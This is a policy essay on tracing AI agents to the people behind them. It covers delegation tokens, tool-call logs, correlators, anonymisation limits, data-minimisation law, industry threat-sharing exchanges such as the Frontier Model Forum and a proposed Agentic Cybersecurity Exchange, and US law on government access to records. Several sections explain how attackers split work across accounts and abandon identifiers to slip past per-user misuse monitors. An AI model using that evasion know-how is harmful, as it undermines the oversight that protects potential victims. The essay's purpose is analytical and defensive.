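*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is one person's proposal to extend OpenID Connect, a protocol that many websites use to let people log in with an account from another company. An agent's token must identify whoever most recently delegated authority to it, but the full delegation chain is optional. When a chain is present, each step records who gave permission to whom, when and for what. The receiving service checks that the recipient in each step is the giver in the next, and that no step widens the permissions. For example, an agent that may only read a calendar cannot authorize a child agent to send money.

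Mittelsteadt and colleagues used this design for their hospital, but it doesn't fully meet their requirements. Nagabhushanaradhya defines a running agent as typically belonging to one task or conversation, so its number may not last beyond that. The identifier of the person who delegated authority may well provide a longer-lasting link. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that the token's contents could allow tracking across services, and that delegation chains may expose an organisation's structure and workflows.

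Entra is Microsoft's system for managing accounts within organisations. According to Microsoft, each agent gets an identifier and can have a sponsor, whom the organisation contacts if something goes wrong. Agents of one kind share a template, so an administrator can disable every sales assistant at once. Each agent's identity works only inside the organisation that created it, even if two companies use the same template. This protects users against tracking between companies, but it also means that investigators cannot connect an attack on both companies using the identifiers alone. The system is now generally available, and Microsoft has published instructions for connecting agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Even within one organisation, the audit logs do not separate agents from other accounts by default, according to Microsoft's FAQ, although the sign-in logs have a filter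 for agents.

Web Bot Auth identifies much less. The agent signs each web request with a private key and sends the address where its operator publishes the matching public key. The website fetches that key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the signer holds a private key matching one published at that address, but not who runs the agent or whether the agent is malicious. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, write that an agent can abandon its address and set up another, because the protocol is meant for honest agents whose operators want websites to recognise them. They also advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, whereas Mittelsteadt and colleagues want identifiers to last so that defenders can correlate activity.

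The two groups also disagree about agents that carry no identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that services could respond to a missing identifier with stricter logging and tighter limits on requests. Meunier and Major hold that a website's operator learns nothing from an unsigned request, "not that it is automated, not that it is human". Meunier and Major's rule is better for the open web, where most requests carry no signature, because the stricter approach would put nearly everyone under suspicion. A bank that runs an interface only for registered agents has more reason to worry about a missing identifier.

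No design had become the common standard by December 2026. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) described the competition as a land grab. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cited a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to a single working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Web Bot Auth has its own IETF working group, but its September 2026 text is still a draft and expires in March 2027. In November, the Linux Foundation took on another candidate, Agent Name Service, which builds on the system that translates website names into network addresses (3BL Media, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*, 2026).

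The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a demonstration project. The EU already requires certain AI systems to be registered, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this requirement probably misses most agents and does not tie a system's behaviour to its registered description. After the IETF's San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked more basic questions in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, including why agents should be identified at all and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

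### Tool-call logs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, the messages it sends to other agents, its intermediate results and the relevant context. It also recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, so that investigators can tell which of several identical copies took an action.

These logs can link agents that share no identifier. If one agent scans a company's network and an agent on a different account later tries passwords on the machines the first one found, the same target addresses appear in both logs. An analyst can then connect the two agents without reading either conversation.

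A list of tool calls can reveal a great deal about an innocent user's private life, such as a search for divorce lawyers, a booking at a clinic or a payment to a trade union, even if the provider deletes every word the user typed. The entries also contain reference numbers that other organisations can look up. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, lists clinic bookings, alumni memberships and bank account references among the harmless identifiers that can come up. Any of these could identify the user behind an anonymous log.

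Before agents, a map app might record where someone went and a bank might record what they bought. An agent that runs errands combines both kinds of data in one sequence. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) argues that privacy rules built around separate apps are no longer enough, because agents carry context across sessions, tools and platforms.

### Correlators and identity checks

An attacker who opens many accounts can keep identifiers and tool calls apart, at least for a while, and can defeat per-user monitors such as Magnet. To connect the accounts, a provider needs correlators, which are data that tie the accounts to one person.

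Attackers can replace an email address in a minute, so defenders look for identifiers that are harder to replace, such as a phone number or, harder still, a payment card. They can also use a device fingerprint, which combines details such as browser version, screen size, fonts and time zone that may be common individually but rare together. Each additional requirement makes it harder for an attacker to open another account, but it also makes honest customers hand over something more personal. A government identity document is the hardest to replace and the most personal, and if a passport scan leaks, the customer cannot change their face or date of birth.

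Correlators also link people who have nothing to do with each other. Fifty employees may use accounts paid for with one company card, and members of a family may share a tablet. Paying with a stolen card links the criminal's account to the card's owner. Device fingerprints are also less reliable than their name suggests. In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that 83.6 percent of 470,161 browsers had a unique fingerprint, but those browsers belonged to visitors to a site about online tracking. *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), by Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, found that only 33.6 percent of about two million fingerprints collected on a popular French website were unique. A match between two accounts may therefore justify further investigation, but it is poor evidence for closing both.

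Identity checks could link agents to users more firmly. Banks use know-your-customer checks to establish who a client is before offering a service. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar checks for companies that rent out computing power. At the time, these companies had no general duty in the United States to verify their customers. The scheme would have covered only customers who used enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim argued that it need not reduce privacy, since providers already measured each customer's use for billing.

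That argument does not carry over to people who use agents. Egan and Heim excluded the use of finished models, and a training threshold would affect only a few organisations. A split attack consists of small, ordinary-looking requests, so a check designed to catch it would have to cover small accounts too, including those of millions of people who only want help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

Providers have tied identity checks to particular models or uses. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its API. Someone had to present a government-issued identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit is aimed at people who open many accounts, but it does not stop an attacker who recruits others or buys stolen documents. In September 2025, OpenAI also said that it might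 ask some ChatGPT users for identification to establish their age. A provider that collects documents to check age also gains a strong way to link records about the same person, whether or not it intends to use the documents for that.

Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* describes a broader proposal, a draft bill by US Senator Mark Warner that would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The Federal Trade Commission would certify independent bodies to vet providers, and could remove providers from its registry for breaking the rules. Warner released the draft for comment before introducing it.

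*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that verifies each person once, rather than each time they start an agent, and links their agents to that verification. The owner registers each agent's public key and accepts a digital credential for it, though some child agents inherit the link from their parent. The paper treats letting every platform permanently see the owner's identity as a serious loss of privacy. Some designs let a person prove that a check took place without becoming trackable.

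### Full transcripts and supposedly anonymous traces

Full transcripts allow the most linking and expose the most private information. An analyst can connect sessions that contain the same cover story, the same target or pieces of the same program, even if the attacker changed every account detail. But the transcripts of innocent users include drafts of letters, questions about symptoms and descriptions of friends and colleagues who never agreed to any provider's terms.

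As a compromise, a company could remove names or keep only a vector, a numerical summary of each request. Brown and colleagues' monitor groups requests by their vectors, but a computer can turn a vector back into text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model that guesses a text, compares the guess's vector with the target vector, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It exactly recovered 92 percent of passages of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. It also recovered full names from clinical notes. Long conversations are harder to reconstruct, and the attack requires access to the program that produced the vectors. Even so, a company that shares vectors of short requests should assume that the recipient can read many of them.

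Removing names from activity records does not help much either, because the pattern of activity can be as distinctive as a name. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of mobile phone location records from 1.5 million people. The records gave position only to the nearest antenna and time only to the hour. Four of these place-and-time points were enough to single out 95 percent of the people, and two were enough for more than half.

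Once a record has been singled out, identifying the person it belongs to takes a few points from another source, such as a receipt or a photograph with a date and place. This limits what a data set can reveal on its own, but the purpose of cross-platform monitoring is to combine sources. An agent's log of deliveries, bookings and payments contains places and times much like those in the phone study, and another service may hold some of the same events under the user's name.

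Encryption hides the content of the traffic between a user and an agent, but not its timing or volume, and different tools produce different patterns. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang and colleagues built a system that used these patterns to recognise which agent a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). The system also guessed users' personal attributes, and its top three guesses included the correct answer 73.9 percent of the time for simulated users and 69.1 percent for real ones. Such a profile does not by itself identify a person. But an internet provider or the operator of an office network could attempt this profiling without the AI company's cooperation, and deleting transcripts would not prevent it.

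### Keeping logs under data-minimisation law

Investigators would like to keep all these records because they cannot know in advance which ones will matter. By contrast, the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what an organisation needs for a stated purpose, and a companion principle limits how long the organisation may keep it. Replacing a user's name with an agent number does not avoid these rules if the organisation can reasonably identify the user from the number, and a registry of the people responsible for agents exists to make that possible.

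Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that keeping detailed identity records for investigations may conflict directly with data minimisation. They mention technical remedies, such as retention limits tied to a particular purpose and proofs that show an agent has permission to act but don't reveal who gave it. They also ask governments to consider whether agent identifiers need legal clarifications or exceptions, because these remedies are complex and not yet widely used.

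The law already permits considerable security logging. The regulation's recitals recognise network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Some laws require records. US health-care rules require a unique name or number for tracking each user of a system that holds patient data, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending this rule to agents. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

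The dispute is therefore about which records are necessary and how long they must be kept. The period needed differs between known cases. Anthropic traced GTG-1002 less than a month after the first confirmed attack activity, so a month of records would have covered most of the activity. The Mexican breach lasted longer, and a provider that deleted all records after thirty days would have lost those from the beginning.

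Azarafrooz found that a short selection of excerpts can work better than the complete log, which also weakens the case for keeping every transcript. A company that claims a record is necessary should be able to show that it helps. Until someone shows this, a broad legal exception would be premature.

A provider could instead set a different retention period for each kind of record. It might keep agent numbers, tool names and flagged excerpts for six months, but delete unflagged transcripts after thirty days. Investigators could then no longer reread an innocent-looking session if a related attack came to light in the third month. None of the monitoring studies so far has measured how often investigators would lose a case for this reason.

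## Exchanges that pool signals among companies and governments

A provider's records cover only its own part of a campaign, however long it keeps them. A signal exchange is an institution that collects threat indicators from many organisations, analyses them and sends out warnings. The largest American AI companies already share findings about threats through an industry body. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want a far more ambitious exchange that might monitor customers' requests as they arrive.

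### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced AI models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three categories of information that members may exchange. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks. The second is threats, by which the forum means attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of suspected attackers, their methods and threat indicators. The third is dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or helping to build biological weapons.

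Members may use what they receive for only nine purposes: improving their threat detection, safeguards, misuse monitoring and incident plans, looking for flaws in their own systems, testing models, training them to be safer, doing safety research and writing internal safety policies. This closed list protects against function creep. For example, it would bar a member from using a rival's report to win customers. But some of the purposes are broad, such as threat detection, which includes building profiles of attackers. The forum describes no outside audit, so customers have to trust the companies to keep to the list.

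The agreement covers attacks on models more clearly than attacks that use models. For example, a customer who uses an agent to break into a water utility does not clearly count as a threat under the forum's definition. Members could probably still share the customer's jailbreak as a flaw and the agent's hacking skill as a dangerous capability.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could be either harmless or harmful in purpose. The forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and by May it was also exploring exchanges with governments. It said the first year's results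 were promising and had led to concrete security improvements, but it gave no figures and no example of a campaign that members had uncovered together.

The forum has published nothing showing that members exchange user-level data, such as account records or conversations, but it has not ruled this out. Details of a suspected attacker could well include an email address or a payment card, and a jailbreak collection might contain prompts copied from real conversations. Members could also remove all of this before sharing, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

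In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. It is adversarial when done on a large scale and against the stronger model's terms of service. Bloomberg Law cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, but *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, treated the news as an announcement by the companies.

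Someone copying a model needs many answers and has good reason to spread the requests over many accounts. An obvious way to catch them would be for companies to compare suspicious accounts with each other. That would be cross-platform monitoring of users, though only of a small number. Whether the companies do this is unknown, and they might share only descriptions of typical request patterns.

Stopping distillation also protects the companies' commercial interests, so this work tests how firmly the forum keeps to safety. Its director defended the work on safety grounds before a House subcommittee in June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) argued that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use it freely if its developer releases it openly. His argument is fair, but it would justify sharing data about nearly any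 large customer who might be training a rival model.

### Three older systems

Proposals for a larger AI exchange draw on systems that already pool signals about fraud and hacking. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched with partners in 2024, collects signs of scams, such as the web address of a fake shop. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, it has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 percent of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. Members pay a fee, but some users, such as national police forces, get certain services free. The exchange runs on Google's cloud service.

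The 60 percent figure is good evidence that companies see different parts of the same problem, but it does not show how many of the signals were correct or how many scams they stopped. Fraud signals are also relatively easy to share because somebody has usually already judged the website or phone number to be suspect. An exchange that accepted only suspect items might never receive the fragments of a split attack.

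CRISP, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, collects data before anyone suspects anything. It began as a US Department of Energy project, and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre now manages it. Each participating utility installs a device at the edge of its business network. Without interfering with the traffic, the device records details such as which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, and sends them to analysts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre. The analysts compare the records from all the utilities with threat information, including classified intelligence, and send warnings back. They can spot an address that attacked one utility even if it leaves only faint traces in another's records.

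CRISP covers about 70 percent of the North American electricity market. This proves that competing companies will agree to install the sensors, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues go further and treat it as proof that automated sharing can work on a large scale. There seems to be no public audit of how many intrusions CRISP detects or how often its warnings are wrong.

Auditors have examined EINSTEIN much more closely. The Department of Homeland Security built it to protect civilian federal agencies, and the cybersecurity agency CISA later took it over. The first version, from 2004, recorded traffic details much like those CRISP collects. The second, from 2008, also scanned the content of traffic for signatures (known patterns of malicious data) and alerted government analysts when it found one. The third could also block some attacks by having internet providers filter agencies' email and stop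 agency computers from reaching known malicious sites.

The scanning covered messages from both the public and government staff. In January 2009, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the second version was lawful if agencies warned their employees through log-on notices or user agreements. It reasoned that, on those terms, outsiders who wrote to the employees also had no legitimate expectation of privacy in those messages, even though nobody had given them the warning. In 2014, the department's inspector general recommended better handling of personal information in the third version.

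The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its main review of EINSTEIN in January 2016. It found that the system compared traffic with known signatures but could not recognise departures from an agency's normal traffic. EINSTEIN's signatures covered 29 of the 489 known vulnerabilities in common software that the auditors picked, or about 6 percent. Agencies and the department sometimes disagreed about whether a warning had arrived, and agencies had mixed views on how useful the warnings were. The department's performance measures did not assess the accuracy of detection.

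Four years later, Russian intelligence officers entered several federal agencies' networks through a corrupted update to SolarWinds' network software. EINSTEIN did not detect them because the attack was new and no one had a signature for it. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 after finding intruders in its own network. Malware that agents keep rewriting, like GTG-20006's, would cause the same problem for a system like this every day.

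EINSTEIN had access to a large share of the government's internet traffic but still missed the most serious known intrusion of its time. This suggests that the amount of data an exchange collects is a poor measure of how well it works. A newer system could check for unusual behaviour as well as signatures, but innocent people often behave unusually too, so false alarms would probably rise.

### The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

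Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, or ACE, which would deal only with AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It would collect signals from AI companies, cloud companies and outside partners and search them for campaigns that no single member could see. It would also issue alerts and pass threat indicators to the organisations at risk. Finally, it would coordinate action against malicious agents. A cloud company might, for example, shut down the computers on which an attacker runs a model. They leave the details of this coordination to later work, but say the institution should be ready for it from the start.

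Membership would extend beyond the leading AI developers. Smaller developers belong in the exchange because an attacker may use a weaker model for part of a job. Cloud companies could partly close the monitoring gap that open-weight models leave, by noticing attacks that run on those models in rented data centres. The exchange would also need members from many countries, like the financial sector's sharing centre, which has member institutions from more than seventy.

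A large membership makes it harder for companies to trust one another with sensitive data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore suggest an inner group of the most important members. Their model is a group of the largest US financial companies, which has worked with the military's Cyber Command to disrupt attacks on banks. This cooperation may be effective, but it shows how a private exchange can become a military partner with little public notice.

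Industry would run the exchange with funding from one or more governments, under a contract that commits the exchange to protecting the public as well as its members. The United States is the obvious sponsor because it hosts so many of the companies. Because American cybersecurity funding is uncertain, the proposal also lists a smaller country or a group of countries as possible sponsors. Membership fees are another option, but organisations that could not pay might then miss the warnings. The exchange could be one central body, a network of linked centres or a set of independent national ones. A central body would find patterns more easily, but a breach would expose more information.

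The most important choice for privacy is what data members share. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that members may have to share raw activity data in near real time if attackers split their work across companies. They suggest putting passive sensors in the gateways that carry requests from customers' software to AI models, to look for signs such as unusual chains of tool use. An alternative is a network of honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract attackers. Ordinary customers have no reason to enter a honeypot, so it would record far fewer of them than the sensors would.

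The comparison with CRISP fails for a sensor at an AI company's gateway. A utility's sensor watches for intruders in the utility's own network and mostly records information about the utility's business, whereas a sensor at an AI company would monitor its customers. The proposal acknowledges that the data may include chat logs and models' written reasoning, and that privacy and competition would be difficult problems. It cites CRISP's success and "global membership" as reasons to think these problems can be overcome. But its coverage figure is for North America, and agreement among utilities is little evidence that millions of customers would accept such a sensor.

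As safeguards, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend strong security and ask members to explore ways to analyse data without pooling it in readable form. They also want research into the smallest amount and variety of data that would still detect attacks. These suggestions are sensible, but the proposal sets no retention period, no closed list of uses and no procedure for a customer whom the exchange wrongly identifies as an attacker. The proposal also suggests studying whether the writing style of prompts could identify attackers who keep changing accounts, though Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede in a footnote that "sometimes a stone is best left unturned". The same technique would identify anyone else who wrote enough prompts.

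The table compares the exchange with the systems that already exist.

| System | Who contributes | What they share | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Flaws in models, threats, dangerous capabilities | The members | Nine listed safety and security uses |
| ACE (proposal) | AI developers, cloud companies and outside partners | Threat indicators, possibly raw activity data and chat logs | The exchange's analysts; alerts go to members, governments and others at risk | Detecting and disrupting malicious agents |
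| Global Signal Exchange | Technology companies and other members | Signs of scams, such as web addresses | Paying members and some police forces | Fighting fraud |
| CRISP | Electric utilities | Records of traffic at the edge of their networks | Analysts at a government laboratory; utilities get warnings | Protecting the electricity system |
| EINSTEIN | Civilian federal agencies | Traffic records, and content that matches a signature | Government analysts; agencies get warnings | Protecting federal networks |

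The ACE would combine the global reach of the fraud exchange with the continuous collection of CRISP, and would handle more personal records than either does. Existing systems provide little evidence about how that combination would work.

Meserole argues for the opposite approach, in which companies share only meaningful and actionable information so that important signals don't get lost in technical detail. This is cheaper and exposes fewer people. But it assumes that a company can recognise an important signal before sharing it, and an attack split into small parts is designed to prevent that. Which approach is better therefore depends on how common such attacks are, and neither GTG-1002 nor the Mexican breach was clearly one.

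Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose a more modest step, a common standard for public alerts about attacks by agents. Companies would state which model version the attackers used, how they got past its safeguards, how much of the work the agents did, and which techniques and tools the attack relied on. OpenAI publishes such reports every few months, and Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 appeared well after the attack. Better alerts would help defenders everywhere without any customer's conversation leaving the company. Attackers would also learn from them what to change, so companies would need to time them carefully.

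### A new centre or the existing ones

The United States has many information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, most of which serve a single industry such as water, finance or health care. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry. The plan gave the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House cyber director. AI companies would probably use the new body to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses.

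In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan for the centre as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no timetable. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

Other government efforts have moved faster. In July 2026, the White House set up a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This sharing has little effect on privacy because a flaw in a hospital's software can be described and fixed without revealing anything about its patients. In November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), a separate White House AI task force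 discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule. The task force also has a subcommittee on law enforcement.

CISA would normally be the obvious link between such groups and industry. But Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force have left the agency out, and that experts warned this could hamper work with operators of essential services. It is unclear which agency would receive the data, and therefore which privacy rules and oversight would apply.

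Some existing bodies think a new one is unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate centre for phishing. It adds that the government can already share information about AI threats through trusted channels. Meserole told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster than starting again. IT-ISAC and Meserole both speak for organisations that a new centre might displace, but the argument about speed looks stronger now that more than a year has passed without the new centre launching.

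Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that the existing bodies are poorly suited to the task. Each industry centre covers one sector and each national response team covers one country, but an attack by agents may cross sectors and borders. Industry centres also exist mainly to defend their members, whereas AI and cloud companies would be sharing data to protect other people. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum for admitting only developers of the most advanced models, excluding cloud companies, and spreading its attention over biology and policy as well as hacking.

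Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three largest cloud businesses, already belong to the forum as AI developers, so the point about cloud companies is weaker than it sounds. They could contribute information from their cloud divisions if the agreement allowed it. The larger gap is the absence of smaller and foreign developers, since a determined attacker could turn to one of those. The forum could admit some of them under its plan to expand, though Chinese companies seem unlikely to join a body whose members are trying to stop Chinese firms from copying their models.

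A trial within an existing body could therefore answer the main question before anyone builds a permanent exchange. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting their sensor scheme as a pilot with a few members from different sectors. EINSTEIN ran for years without adequate measures of its accuracy, so such a pilot should measure how many campaigns the pooled data reveals that separate monitoring misses, and how many innocent customers it flags.

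### The American law on sharing

Any exchange with American members depends heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA). The act lets companies share threat indicators with one another and with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects them from lawsuits over this sharing, including under antitrust law, under which an agreement among competitors might otherwise count as collusion.

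The act also requires a company, before sharing an indicator, to remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows to be personal information about a specific individual. The act has allowed federal agencies to use indicators for some purposes beyond cybersecurity from the beginning. They may use them to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to prosecute crimes such as identity fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A company that shared data with the government under the act could not limit the government to a list of uses as narrow as the forum's.

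It is unclear whether the act covers the data an AI exchange would pool. The act defines a threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify one of several things, such as a vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A server address that an attacker used plainly qualifies, and a jailbreak probably does too. A continuous feed of requests from customers who are not under suspicion fits the definition poorly, because most of it describes no threat. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

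The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, with lapses in between. The latest extension runs out on December 11, 2026. The IT Nerd (2026) noted in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* that the same stopgap law extended the National Cybersecurity Protection System, the programme that includes EINSTEIN, until that date. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the sharing act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that thirty-five business groups had asked for the ten-year renewal in a letter, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

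The main obstacle to a long renewal of the act is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency CISA and the FBI more than to the sharing of threat indicators, and his opponents say he confuses the agency with the act. Even so, a rule against using contact with companies to influence lawful speech would be worth having in an AI exchange too, because the exchange would put officials in regular contact with companies that handle a great deal of what people read and write.

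The repeated deadlines have done less damage than industry warnings might suggest. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. Companies with established arrangements can apparently keep sharing under short extensions. A new exchange would ask its members for more sensitive data than they share now, and their lawyers would probably want protection that lasts more than a few months.

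## Government access to AI companies' records

The sharing act covers only threat indicators. American authorities obtain most of what an AI company holds, such as conversations, account details and logs of agents' actions, by other means. The main law governing this access is the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Congress apparently meant the Stored Communications Act to add protection because the Constitution might offer none for data on someone else's computer.

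| Route | What it takes | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The user's consent or another exception in the act | Conversations or account records |
| Emergency disclosure | The provider's good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury | Records that bear on the danger |
| Subpoena | A demand from investigators, usually without a judge | Name, address, payment card, network addresses, session times |
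| Court order | Specific facts that persuade a judge the records are relevant | Other records about the account |
| Warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Conversations |
| National security letter | A written certification by the FBI, without a judge | Subscriber and billing records |
| Foreign intelligence order | Approval by a secret court | Conversations and records of suspected foreign agents |
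| Purchase | Money | Whatever a data broker sells |

An investigator can use a subpoena, without asking a judge, to obtain payment card details, network addresses and session times from AI companies. Matching these records can link a user's accounts at several companies. The investigator needs a warrant only to read the conversations.

### What communications law permits

The Stored Communications Act forbids the companies it covers to reveal the contents of customers' communications to anyone, unless an exception applies. It protects account records less, forbidding companies only to give them to a governmental entity. The act therefore doesn't stop two AI companies from telling each other which card paid for a suspicious account, but neither may volunteer that information to the police unless an exception applies.

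*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) lists the main exceptions that allow, but do not require, a provider to disclose records. They include the user's consent, protection of the provider's own rights and property, and emergencies. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though lawyers often question whether that is enough.

It is not certain that the act covers chatbots. It applies to "electronic communication services" such as email and "remote computing services" such as cloud storage. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that AI companies provide at least one of these. For more than twenty years, courts have accepted that data passing between a person and a website is a communication, even though only a machine answers, and they have treated search queries as the contents of communications.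 Chatbot prompts and replies look much like these. A federal agent who sought a warrant for OpenAI's records in 2025 cited the act, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a standard form.

But the act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider is not authorized to access them for any purpose other than storage or processing. An AI company that reads chats to train models or look for misuse may not meet that condition. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted similar reasoning about Snap and Meta, though the state's supreme court then agreed to review the case. If this reasoning prevails, customers of the companies that monitor most closely could have the least protection under the act.

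In a panel discussion described by the law firm Perkins Coie, lawyers warned that a court might find that users have no reasonable expectation of privacy when they rely on layers of agents or outside plug-ins, because so many organisations may see the data.

The government can avoid most of these rules by buying data. A provider covered by the act may not sell account records to the government, but the act does not bind a broker who obtained similar data from an app or a shop. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) write in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that police and intelligence agencies buy sensitive data this way, and that secrecy makes the practice hard to challenge in court. They want Congress to ban these purchases.

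Intelligence orders are even harder to examine. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each target. The operators of GTG-1002 would be obvious candidates. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data, almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its agencies from many of its rules. Linked records from several AI companies would be well suited to this kind of analysis.

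### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

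Applied literally, the third-party doctrine would leave almost everything on the internet unprotected. The Supreme Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone companies' records of the antennas a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of such records. It reasoned that the records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers do, and that people don't really share them by choice, since modern life requires a phone.

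The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police had obtained a warrant that made Google search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building. Google eventually gave them three names. The government argued that police had used only two hours of data and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the location service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments because even short records can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to some service. She compared the location records to emails, documents and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

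Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as Chatrie's own "papers and effects". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the third-party doctrine should have settled the case. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling probably won't help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant.

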